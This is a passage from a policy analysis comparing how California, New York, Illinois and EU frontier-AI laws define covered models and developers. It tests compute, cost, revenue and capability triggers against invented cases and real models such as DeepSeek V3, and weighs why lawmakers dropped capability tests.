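When asked in September whether she regretted the amendments, Hochul did not answer directly but said there was room to strengthen the law in the next session, according to World Journal's *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」*. She suggested a "kill switch" for advanced models, an idea that follows California's lead, according to Edwards (2026) in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*. This would add a duty without changing the law's trigger.

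At the end of October, Gounardes and Assembly Member Jordan Wright introduced S10731, known as the RAISE Act 2.0, to change the trigger. The bill would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion over three years on developing frontier models. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the aim is to reach well-funded companies that have not yet released a public product. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes the bill as extending the law, which suggests that the spending test would add companies to those covered by the revenue test, but StateScoop's account can be read as saying that it would replace the revenue test.

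A spending test would thus return, in a different form, seven months after Hochul signed its removal. The June 2025 test added up compute costs over all time. The new one would count development spending more generally over the previous three years, with a threshold ten times higher. It would cover a laboratory that spent $400 million a year and had no sales, but not one whose only spending was a single burst of $900 million.

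Covered developers would also have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research, which would give capability a direct legal effect. DIGIT could limit the computing a developer used for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and state-licensed examiners would check companies' own assessments. The bill would still need the signature of the governor who removed the last spending test.

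### Illinois draws the same line

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, nine months after Newsom signed California's SB 53. The Act defines frontier models and large frontier developers as California does, and has no cost floor or distillation rule. As in California and New York, capability thresholds appear only in the developer's own framework.

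| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audits | No | No | From 2028 |
| First official review that may recommend changes | By 2027 | 2028 | By 2029 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have created "a de facto national compliance standard", since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. The law firm Crowell takes much the same view in a client alert on the Illinois law. The description is already fair for the trigger, because New York and Illinois copied California's definitions of who is covered. It fits the duties less well, because both states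 changed them.

Because the three definitions are identical, each is harder to change. A state that lowered its compute threshold or added a capability test would lose the uniformity that Hochul cited as her reason for adopting California's test, and companies could fairly complain of a patchwork. Raising the threshold, which California may want to do as more models pass 10^26 operations, would cause the same problem. To keep the definitions identical, each legislature would have to act separately, and the three official reviews begin in different years.

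## Which models and companies each definition would catch

Lawmakers wrote several tests between 2024 and 2026, including the one that California enacted and New York and Illinois copied. Applying each test to the same cases shows how much the choice of test mattered.

The cases below are invented. Unless otherwise stated, the developer trains in 2026, pays $2 per chip-hour, had $2 billion of revenue last year and has trained no other model. Each model is general-purpose, a chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 operations, and algorithms improve threefold a year, as in the earlier examples.

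- **Cheap computing:** a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations when a chip-hour costs $1, for $83 million.
- **Efficient model:** a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, for $42 million, that performs as well as the best models of 2024.
- **Distilled model:** a $6 million model (4.3 × 10^24 operations) trained on the answers of another company's frontier model.
- **Rich laboratory:** a 2 × 10^26 model that cost $278 million, from a company with investors and no revenue.
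- **Many medium runs:** ten separate models of 6 × 10^25 operations, each costing $83 million.
- **Retrained open model:** 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, costing $69 million, on a 2 × 10^26 model that another company has published.

| Case | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 1047, September 2024 | SB 53, 16 July 2025 | RAISE, June 2025 | SB 53 as enacted and RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
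| Cheap computing | Covered | Not covered | Full duties | Not covered | Full duties |
| Efficient model | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Distilled model | Probably not until 2027 | Not covered | Not covered | Frontier model, but no duties | Not covered |
| Rich laboratory | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Full duties | Light duties |
| Many medium runs | All ten covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
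| Retrained open model | Original developer answers for it | Retrainer answers for it | Retrainer arguably covered | Retrainer probably not covered | Retrainer probably not covered |

The last column covers both laws because they have "identical scopes", as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) puts it. New York's few extra qualifiers hardly matter here. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state and at the Empire AI consortium, a public research computing project. SB 53 has no such exemption.

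### Explaining the table

The cheap run falls below both dollar floors, but at $2 per chip-hour it would cost $167 million and exceed them. In both bills the developer made the price estimate. New York's June text was a little stricter because the New York State Senate version specified average published prices in the United States, so a developer could not have used a private discount or cheap foreign electricity to get under the floor. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* specifies only "average market prices".

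The April text would probably have covered the efficient model. If efficiency triples each year, 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026 are equivalent to 2.7 × 10^26 in 2024, which is above the 10^26 benchmark. Coverage is uncertain because nobody was known to have trained a 10^26 model in 2024, so matching the best real models of that year might not have been enough. If the same developer had also trained a larger model, the July text of SB 53 would have covered the efficient one too, but the enacted law would not.

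The distilled model has the equivalent of 3.9 × 10^25 operations at 2024 efficiency, so the April text would not cover it on compute alone. A year later, the same $6 million model would just pass the compute threshold. It was a frontier model under New York's June text, but its maker was $94 million short of the spending threshold for a large developer. The duties would have applied if a company with an existing $200 million flagship model had made it.

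The definitions differ most in how they treat the rich laboratory. The 8 July version of SB 53 would have imposed full duties on it, the 16 July version would have imposed none, and the enacted law imposes light ones. New York's June text would have covered the laboratory only after it had trained a frontier model, whereas SB 53 covers a developer from the start of training. This difference had little practical effect, because New York's duties began at deployment.

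Under New York's June text, if the laboratory sold the model outright, a buyer that took all the intellectual property rights became the large developer. Neither enacted law has a similar rule. Under both, a buyer that has trained no models is not a frontier developer, however high its revenue, unless it buys the laboratory itself and becomes an affiliate.

The ten medium runs fall outside every definition except April's because they produce ten separate models. If the company instead trains one model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then trains it further with another 6 × 10^25, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and SB 53 covers it. SB 1047's final text would probably have left it out, because its rule for fine-tuning applied only to models that were already covered. New York's June text counted only the cost of "the final training run", so each stage might have stayed under $100 million. A company's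 choice between training an old model further and starting a new one can therefore affect whether a law covers the company.

The definitions give four different results for the retrained open model. Under the California Legislature's April 2024 text, it would have been a "derivative model", exempt from the duties that applied before training. Under the September text, the retrainer would have been a developer, because it had passed both fine-tuning thresholds. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) defines a developer as whoever does the initial training, including by fine-tuning on that scale. A retrainer might have argued that reinforcement learning is not fine-tuning. The April text defined fine-tuning as training "with new data", and in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own graded attempts. That argument would probably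 have failed, since the attempts are new data.

The July text of SB 53 arguably added the original developer's operations to the retrainer's, for a total of 2.5 × 10^26. The enacted law probably counts only the operations the retrainer itself used, as in the earlier example of companies A and B. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the count as cumulative, which is true of the model, but the retrainer's own share is only half the threshold. The retrainer's final run cost $69 million, which is below the cost floor in New York's June text.

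### How many models exceed 10^26 operations

It is unclear which side of SB 53's compute threshold current models fall on. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also states that no current model meets the threshold. These claims cannot both be right, because a company is a frontier developer only if it has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

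The claim about models is weaker. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates training compute from public clues, estimated that at least two models released in February 2025 exceeded the threshold, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. By the middle of that year, it had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations.

Forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 operations vary widely. The median projection quoted earlier, 81 models by the end of 2028, has a 90% interval of 45 to 148. In the same forecast, the number of new models above the threshold rises each year. A relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would instead cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the law's coverage stable, but developers would have to know how much compute the largest run had used.

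The 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites projections that some models would use about 100 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. GPT-4 used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so these projections imply 2 × 10^27 in 2026 and 2 × 10^29 in 2030. By 2030, a model trained with 10^26 operations would have used about 1/2,000 as much compute as the largest model. The projections date from early 2025 and depend on spending and electricity supply continuing to grow, so the 2030 figure is much less certain.

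The number of covered companies will rise more slowly than the number of covered models, because a few developers train most large models. SB 53 requires one framework per large company but a transparency report for each new frontier model. More models will therefore mostly mean more reports from the same companies, until training with 10^26 operations becomes cheap enough for newcomers.

### GPT-5 and the compute used after pre-training

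Capability and compute do not always rise together, even within one company. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5, released that August, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI had made GPT-4.5 mainly by enlarging pre-training. By the time it trained GPT-5, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks was giving more improvement per dollar, but preparing enough good tasks to use a very large amount of compute this way takes time. With competitors close behind, it made sense to apply a lot of reinforcement learning to a smaller model and release it. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again as developers learned to scale the new method.

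This is an outside inference, and OpenAI has not published either figure. If it is right, GPT-5 could have been on either side of 10^26. SB 53 requires no transparency report on a model below that threshold, even if the model is better than its developer's larger one.

Reinforcement learning also makes the compute count less certain. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and a training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Only the last step looks like traditional training. The attempts are ordinary use of the model, and they can take most of the compute.

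Take a model with 7 × 10^25 operations of pre-training. Its developer spends 4 × 10^25 on generating attempts and 10^25 on adjusting the parameters:

- counting only the adjustments: 7 × 10^25 + 10^25 = 8 × 10^25;
- counting the attempts as well: 7 × 10^25 + 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act include "computing for" reinforcement learning. The most natural reading covers the compute a model uses to generate its attempts at training tasks, because it has nothing to learn from without them. The definitions do not mention compute used by a separate grading model, by a model that writes training examples, or for trial runs that the developer abandons. The main compute counts in SB 1047 and New York's June text did not mention reinforcement learning.

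Leaving out compute used after pre-training mattered little when it was about 1% of the total. In 2025 the amount varied much more. DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, about 5% of what it reported for pre-training the underlying model. xAI indicated at the launch of Grok 4 that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. At that ratio, a developer that counted only pre-training would report about half its total.

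### Algorithmic progress and the price of compute

The threefold improvement assumed in these examples is near the middle of a wide range. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to 14 months. It is based on more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023.

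From 2024 to 2027, that interval makes a large difference. The table shows what it takes to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, assuming a chip-hour still costs $2.

| Compute needed halves every | Improvement per year | Operations needed in 2027 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^23 | $0.9 million |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^24 | $6 million |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million |

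Under SB 1047's April text, developers would have had to deal with this uncertainty. A university laboratory might be able to train a covered model under the top row's assumptions, but only a well-funded company could under the bottom row's. The efficient model in the first table would easily be covered at the fast and middle rates. At the slowest rate, its 3 × 10^25 operations in 2026 would be equivalent to about 9.8 × 10^25 in 2024, just short of the baseline.

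The historical rate of algorithmic progress may not apply to any particular year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) examined a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and could trace less than a hundredfold to individual innovations. They attributed most of the rest to the adoption of the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage grows with scale. A large one-off change like this would make the average rate a misleading forecast. However, measuring how well a model predicts text leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, which have been large since 2024.

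Cost estimates differ almost as much. Foley's *California Dreamin'* (2024) put the cost of training with 10^26 operations at about $100 million, which made SB 1047's two thresholds roughly equal at the time. A year later, the 8 July text of SB 53 included a finding that 10^26 operations captured "only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". Computing had not become several times more expensive, so the finding probably included spending on staff, experiments and failed runs, or described models well above the threshold. The committee deleted the finding when it added the revenue test, and the enacted law does not contain it.

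Hardware performance per dollar improves fairly steadily, doubling about every 2.1 years by the figure Heim and Koessler cite. Rental prices are less regular. They fall when new chips arrive and can rise when demand exceeds supply, so a law with a dollar floor could stop covering some models one year and cover similar ones the next. Developers can also get more operations from the same chip by using less precise numbers. All of these laws count an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, although the 8-bit operation costs much less.

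### DeepSeek as a test of compute triggers

DeepSeek is the most useful real example because it published enough figures to check. It reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours, which it valued at $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million. The total excludes earlier research and experiments. At the chip speed used in this section's examples, the run took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

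A second estimate does not depend on the chips. When a language model trains on one token, each parameter it uses costs about two operations to process the token and four more to calculate the adjustment. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The two estimates are within about a fifth of each other, and both are about 1/30 of the threshold or slightly more. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is built from specialised parts and doesn't use most of them on any one token. Hooker asked whether a law should count them all. Doing so gives 6 × 10^25 operations, still below the 10^26 threshold.

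A dispute over how to count V3's training compute would therefore not have brought the model under a trigger based on compute alone. Kimi K2, a July 2025 model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, would not have met such a trigger either. Moonshot reported that the model used 32 billion parameters per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^24 operations of pre-training.

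SB 1047's equivalent-capability clause might also have missed V3. The clause would have covered a model only if it was trained with enough computing power to be expected to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. V3 was trained that same year with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and hardly anyone would have expected that to be enough. V3 did come close to the best models then on sale, but those had also used less than 10^26 operations. The clause was better suited to gradual improvements in methods than to a developer that was unusually efficient from the start.

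A revenue test would have been no better at catching DeepSeek. In early 2025 the company calculated that its models would have earned $562,027 in one day if it had charged every user the full price of R1. That is about $205 million a year, though DeepSeek said its real income was substantially lower. The theoretical figure exceeds the $100 million threshold of July 2025 but not the enacted law's $500 million. Revenue from the hedge fund High-Flyer would also count under the rule on common control, because DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls both companies.

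Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so whether SB 53 covers it depends only on its compute. The same is true of other large Chinese companies with efficient models.

These figures describe models from 2024 and 2025. A Chinese developer's later models could exceed the threshold, and outsiders can repeat the calculation only if the developer publishes the model's design and the number of training tokens.

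### What outsiders cannot know

Developers of closed models seldom publish those numbers. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware and training compute, and other leading companies have mostly disclosed just as little. Outsiders can only estimate the total training compute of closed models released in 2026, and the estimates depend on guesses about how the developer used its chips.

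Even if a newspaper correctly reports that a company trained a model on 100,000 chips, each three times as fast as an A100, readers can't tell from that whether the model crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. If the run lasted 60 days at 20% of peak speed, it took 9.7 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. If it lasted 120 days at 50%, it took 4.9 × 10^26, well above it. Both scenarios are plausible, and reinforcement learning would add an unknown amount.

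According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the required transparency report does not have to state a model's training compute. A published report also does not show that a model is above the threshold, because a company may publish one voluntarily.

Companies listed on a stock exchange publish their revenue. Most others don't, though those above $500 million are usually easy to spot. Outsiders can't reliably tell how much of a model's ability came from distillation, what a company paid for compute, or whether it has trained a larger model that it uses only internally. Such a model could make the company a frontier developer without any public sign.

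### The errors of each definition

A definition can miss a dangerous model (a false negative) or cover a harmless one (a false positive). Nobody knows exactly which models are dangerous, but we can say which kinds each definition would misclassify and whether those errors would grow.

**SB 1047, April 2024.** Its main false negatives were specialised models and unusually efficient ones like V3. Its fixed 2024 baseline would have produced more false positives every year. By 2027, at the middle rate of progress, it would have covered every competent $6 million model, and the harmless ones would have needed the limited duty exemption to be excluded.

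**SB 1047, September 2024.** The number of false negatives would have grown every year, as better algorithms and cheaper computing let stronger models stay under the thresholds. The false positives would have been large models with narrow abilities, because the definition covered any AI model, not just general-purpose ones. Cost would have limited their number, since a developer is unlikely to spend $150 million training a model on weather records.

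The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have missed rich laboratories without sales, which was its worst false negative. Among the companies it did cover, it would have missed fewer models than later versions, because one large training run brought in the company's other foundation models. This rule also produced false positives. The text covered a person who "has trained" a large model, with no time limit, so a company that trained one in 2025 and only small ones afterward would still have had to explain each year why the small ones were harmless. The Attorney General could have corrected this from 2027.

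The June 2025 version of RAISE missed efficient models trained without distillation, and distilled models from developers that had spent less than $100 million. It could also have covered a harmless $6 million customer-service model if a large developer had distilled it from its flagship and it was broadly as capable as the flagship. It would have covered fewer distilled models as prices fell, because a student model counted only if its teacher had cost more than $100 million. If prices fell as assumed earlier, a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2028 would cost $74 million, so neither it nor any model distilled from it would be covered.

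**SB 53 as enacted and RAISE as amended.** Both kinds of error grow. Better algorithms put more capable models below the threshold, including those of the largest companies, and a company can heavily retrain a published model without clear duties. 10^26 operations also keep getting cheaper. On the same price assumption, they would cost about $19 million in 2030, which a bank or supermarket chain with $500 million of revenue could spend on its own general-purpose model. It would then have the full duties of a large frontier developer for a model thousands of times smaller than the leaders'. Inflation adds slightly to the effect, since at 3% a year $500 million in 2030 would be worth about $430 million in 2025 money.

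## Why capability was not kept as a trigger: the explanations compared

Lawmakers removed a capability test, or the power to create one, three times. Wiener deleted SB 1047's equivalent-capability clause in June 2024. In September 2025, amendments to SB 53 removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covered, a power that could have been used to add a capability test. In December 2025, New York's governor and legislature agreed to drop the distillation rule.

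Drafters and outside observers have given or implied five explanations for why capability was not kept as a trigger. Each leads to predictions about when a test should disappear, what should replace it and who should have complained.

| Explanation | Timing | Replacement wording | Objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and start-ups opposed it | Soon after complaints peak | Something that relieves the objectors | Companies the test would cover |
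| Developers must know their duties before training | While duties begin before training | A measure they can work out in advance | People who train models |
| Tests are too immature for a statute | Early, with a return as tests improve | A stopgap, with a power to revise it | Scientists and testing bodies |
| States want one standard | After another state has a law | The other state's words | Companies operating in several states |
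| Politicians want to show that the law covers only large firms | When critics say the bill hurts small ones | A sum of money, even one that changes little | Start-ups and their investors |

### Start-ups, trade groups and the $100 million

Groups representing the largest technology companies opposed SB 1047 from February 2024, while start-ups became much more vocal only in about May, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The capability clause survived months of trade-group opposition, including an attack on the clause itself in April, but was removed within weeks of the start-ups joining in. The trade groups had also attacked it again in a letter of 8 May, which SIIA published.

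On 20 May, the day before the Senate voted, Wiener's *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) acknowledged "good faith concerns" about smaller developers and academic researchers. He had been meeting people from start-ups, universities and the open-source community, and was considering changes to the definition of a covered model. The letter is the best evidence from a drafter that these groups' complaints mattered.

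Deleting the capability clause makes more sense as a response to the fear that it would eventually cover small developers than as a fix for unclear wording. Wiener could have clarified the clause by defining its benchmarks, and the bill already required the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on the definition by July 2026. MultiState attributes the deletion to the concern about small developers, but that is an outside interpretation. Neither Wiener's letter nor Transformer's account of the town hall where he announced the $100 million floor explains the deletion.

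The $100 million cost floor is consistent with a wish to show that the bill affected only large firms. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost $139 million, so in 2024 the floor excluded almost no models that met the compute threshold. Wiener's letter had described covered models as costing over $100 million before the bill made that a requirement. The commentary *SB 1047 is weakened* said the change would "very explicitly and clearly" show that the bill applied to a handful of big companies.

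More than 140 companies signed a letter from Y Combinator that welcomed the amendments but still objected to the bill, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. That doesn't count against either explanation, since a concession can fail to end opposition.

Concern for start-ups also explains much of SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in July 2025 that it added the revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". This concern explains less in New York, where the June text already imposed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million on frontier models, so start-ups gained little from the removal of the distillation rule. According to Lapowsky's sources, Hochul's rewrite went further than the local industry group Tech:NYC had asked. One source's "gut reaction" was that an industry-funded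 political committee had scared the governor. That source was guessing and disliked the rewrite, and Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions.

### Early notice and immature tests

Researchers objected to judging a model before it existed. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047* quotes the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley, who thought the bill was naive about what anyone could do before training. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave a similar reason for abolishing the limited duty exemption. But the committee was discussing the exemption rather than the definition, and Wiener had deleted the clause two weeks earlier.

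New York is a better test of this explanation. Under the June 2025 text, the developer of a distilled model had no duties until it deployed the model, and by then it could run tests. If the need for early notice had been the obstacle, the rule should have survived. SB 53 is similar, since most of its duties apply at or after release. Its July text directed the Attorney General to aim for early determinations "if possible", and the committee still expected that a later definition might use capabilities. The need for early notice is a good reason to avoid relying on capability forecasts, but a law can use measured capabilities if its duties can begin after the measurement.

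The explanation with the most expert support is that capability tests were immature. California's working group thought capability thresholds were promising but not ready, and the trade groups' May 2024 letter asked California to wait until NIST, the federal standards institute, had finished its work. But if this were the reason, drafters would be expected to keep some way to bring capability back. SB 53's July text included one, and the September amendments removed it. Keeping it would have done no harm while the tests were poor, because the Attorney General did not have to use the power to add a capability trigger. Immature tests can therefore explain why SB 53 began with a count of operations, but they are a weak reason for removing the option to change it.

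### One standard across states

This explanation fits New York best and SB 1047 hardly at all. In June 2024 no state had a frontier AI law for SB 1047 to match. The trade groups wanted consistency with federal policy, and deleting the capability clause brought the bill closer to the compute-only threshold of 10^26 in Biden's order, but the same amendment also moved the bill away from the order by adding a $100 million cost threshold.

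By December 2025, New York had California's law to copy. City & State (2025) describes Hochul's proposal as a complete rewrite, which she at first treated as her best offer, and says legislative leaders later strengthened it. The strengthened law still kept California's definitions almost exactly, as one would expect if matching California mattered most in the definitions.

Hochul spoke of a "unified benchmark", and the National Law Review connects the $500 million figure to that aim. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* says the earlier text could have led to different compliance regimes on opposite coasts. The federal threat to state laws gave her another reason to avoid standing out. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, that threat included lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

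Hochul also complained in her signing memorandum of a lack of "adequate specificity", possibly referring to the distillation rule. The drafters' stated reasons are concern for start-ups, the difficulty of judging untrained models, uniformity and precision. None of them publicly gave unreliable tests as the reason for a removal.

### How much three decisions can settle

The three cases are not independent, because Wiener wrote both California bills, the same Assembly committee amended both, and New York copied the second. Some of the same investors and trade groups also lobbied in both states. Several causes were present each time, so the record cannot show how much each one contributed.

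Uniformity was not the only cause, because it does not explain the 2024 removal. Early notice does not explain the New York removal, and immature tests do not explain why SB 53 lost its power of revision. Opposition is consistent with all three removals, but it is weak evidence of their cause because somebody opposes almost every bill that legislators narrow.

Bill texts also leave out private negotiations. A legislator might have dropped a clause to win one colleague's vote and never said so. Two states whose governors both asked for narrower bills are a poor guide to what legislators elsewhere would accept.

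### The European power to designate

The European Union did put a capability test into law. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to meet this test. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

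The European definition resembles SB 1047's clause, but its baseline moves with the most advanced models, so cheaper training does not by itself bring in more developers each year. The Commission can also decide doubtful cases. The definition may technically apply to an efficient model before the Commission decides, but in practice the developer can probably wait for that decision.

Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos to show why general capability matters. The model's skill at cyberattack seems to come from being good at understanding and changing software, so a law that covered only specialised hacking models would not apply to it.

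The Commission has made little use of its power to designate so far, and no designation based on capability appears to be public. It has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In late August it sent requests for information, and by October it was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, and a request does not imply a breach. The scientific panel of 60 experts has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

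Models released before the duties began in August 2025, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1, also have a transition period until August 2027, so even a prompt designation would have had little immediate effect on those two.

The EU legislated before the tests were ready and left the Commission to judge the evidence, which weakens the argument that a statute must wait for mature tests. The AI Office has since been asking experts how to evaluate the riskiest models, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. The lack of an agency is not a full explanation either. SB 1047 as passed would have let a state agency update the operation counts with the approval of a Board of Frontier Models, but Newsom's veto left California without such a body. New York did create an office but gave it no say over the thresholds.

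### Federal bills and newer state proposals

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a federal framework that named risks in its scope. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for use in fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity. Developers know a model's intended use in advance, so they could apply that test without measuring the model's capabilities. The framework would not have covered a small biology model, because a model also had to exceed 10^26 operations. The senators introduced a bill that December, but it lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025.

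Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill, which has not become law, would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control. It also uses 10^26 operations to decide which systems to test, though the Energy Secretary could propose another definition. Only Trump's order of June 2026 uses capability to decide coverage, and participation is voluntary.

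The state proposals from autumn 2026, New York's RAISE Act 2.0 and Newsom's plan for mandatory standards, also use capability mainly after a company is covered. If California applied its new standards to all AI companies, as one account suggests, test results would matter much more because companies would not first have to meet a size threshold.

### Precise rules and flexible standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the content of a duty in advance, from standards, which leave some of it to whoever applies the law later. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules make more sense for decisions that come up often.

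Suppose that writing a statutory list of benchmarks costs $2 million and each developer then spends $10,000 checking its model against the list. A vague reference to "commonly used" benchmarks costs $100,000 to write, but each developer spends $100,000 on lawyers and experts. For *n* decisions, the two cost the same when

2,000,000 + 10,000*n* = 100,000 + 100,000*n*,

which gives *n* ≈ 21. With five decisions, the standard costs $0.6 million in all and the rule $2.05 million. With 81, the standard costs $8.2 million and the rule $2.8 million. The prices are invented, but they show why a standard could suit a law with a handful of possible subjects and become expensive as more developers approach the line. Every developer near the line has to check, including those that turn out not to be covered.

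A threshold based on the number of operations takes less work to write than either alternative, because California could copy it from Biden's executive order. Once the law applies, though, the threshold misses some dangerous models and covers some harmless ones. Kaplow's comparison therefore doesn't settle the choice unless it includes those errors.

The US Constitution also limits how vague a law can be. A law must give people fair notice of what it requires and must not invite arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that made judges imagine the "ordinary" version of a crime and then decide whether it was risky enough. The Court objected to combining an imagined case with an uncertain degree of risk, but it did not generally object to applying a flexible standard to what somebody had actually done.

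SB 1047's clause had a similar weakness because it compared a model's expected performance with that of a hypothetical 2024 model. New York's distillation rule was less vulnerable because it compared two real models, although its phrase "similar or equivalent" was still vague.

The clause might well have survived a vagueness challenge. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation with civil penalties, because companies can take advice and ask regulators for clarification. The test is stricter if a law restricts speech, and developers might have argued that publishing a model's parameters is speech. No court had to decide, because California's provision never became law and New York repealed its own. In their letter, the trade groups called SB 1047 vague but made no constitutional claim. Vagueness was a good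 reason to change the clause, but legislators could have defined a benchmark, named a baseline or let an agency decide instead of deleting it.

### A developer's own finding as the trigger

In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk under its own safety framework (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A state law could require any company that concludes a model has reached the highest danger level in its own framework to notify the state and let outsiders test the model before release.

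With this trigger, nobody would have to predict a model's ability before training, and a company could hardly claim not to understand its own finding. The trigger would work for an efficient or distilled model as well as for a large one. But it would apply only to companies that have a framework and use it, so a small developer that never tested its model would have no duty.

A capability trigger would also give companies a reason to avoid finding dangerous capabilities. A company could set its capability thresholds higher, test less thoroughly or call a worrying result inconclusive. SB 53 already creates some of this pressure, because a large developer has to do what its framework promises at each threshold. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is a weak deterrent. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every 18 hours, so a delay of even a few days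 could cost it more than the fine. Whistleblower protections and the risk to a company's reputation are probably stronger deterrents.

Companies may also be tempted to overrate their models, because a "Critical" rating advertises a powerful product. A company might welcome that rating if the resulting duties were light or also fell on its competitors.

Federal product-safety law has a better version of the idea. A manufacturer must report when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The duty depends on the information, so a company cannot avoid it by declining to draw the conclusion, and regulators treat the company as knowing what reasonable care would have revealed. An AI law could similarly require a report when test results or incidents would lead a reasonable developer to conclude that a model gives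 serious help with harms such as attacks on infrastructure. This standard is flexible, but it applies to a real model and existing evidence, and *Johnson* left standards of that kind in place.

A state could also treat one company's finding as a warning about the others. If OpenAI reported a dangerous cyber ability, every developer above a low compute threshold would have to test for the same ability within, say, 60 days. Reporting honestly would then put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage to its rivals. The state would need to check OpenAI's finding, since a leading company might otherwise use such a report to burden competitors. Developers below the threshold would still escape testing.
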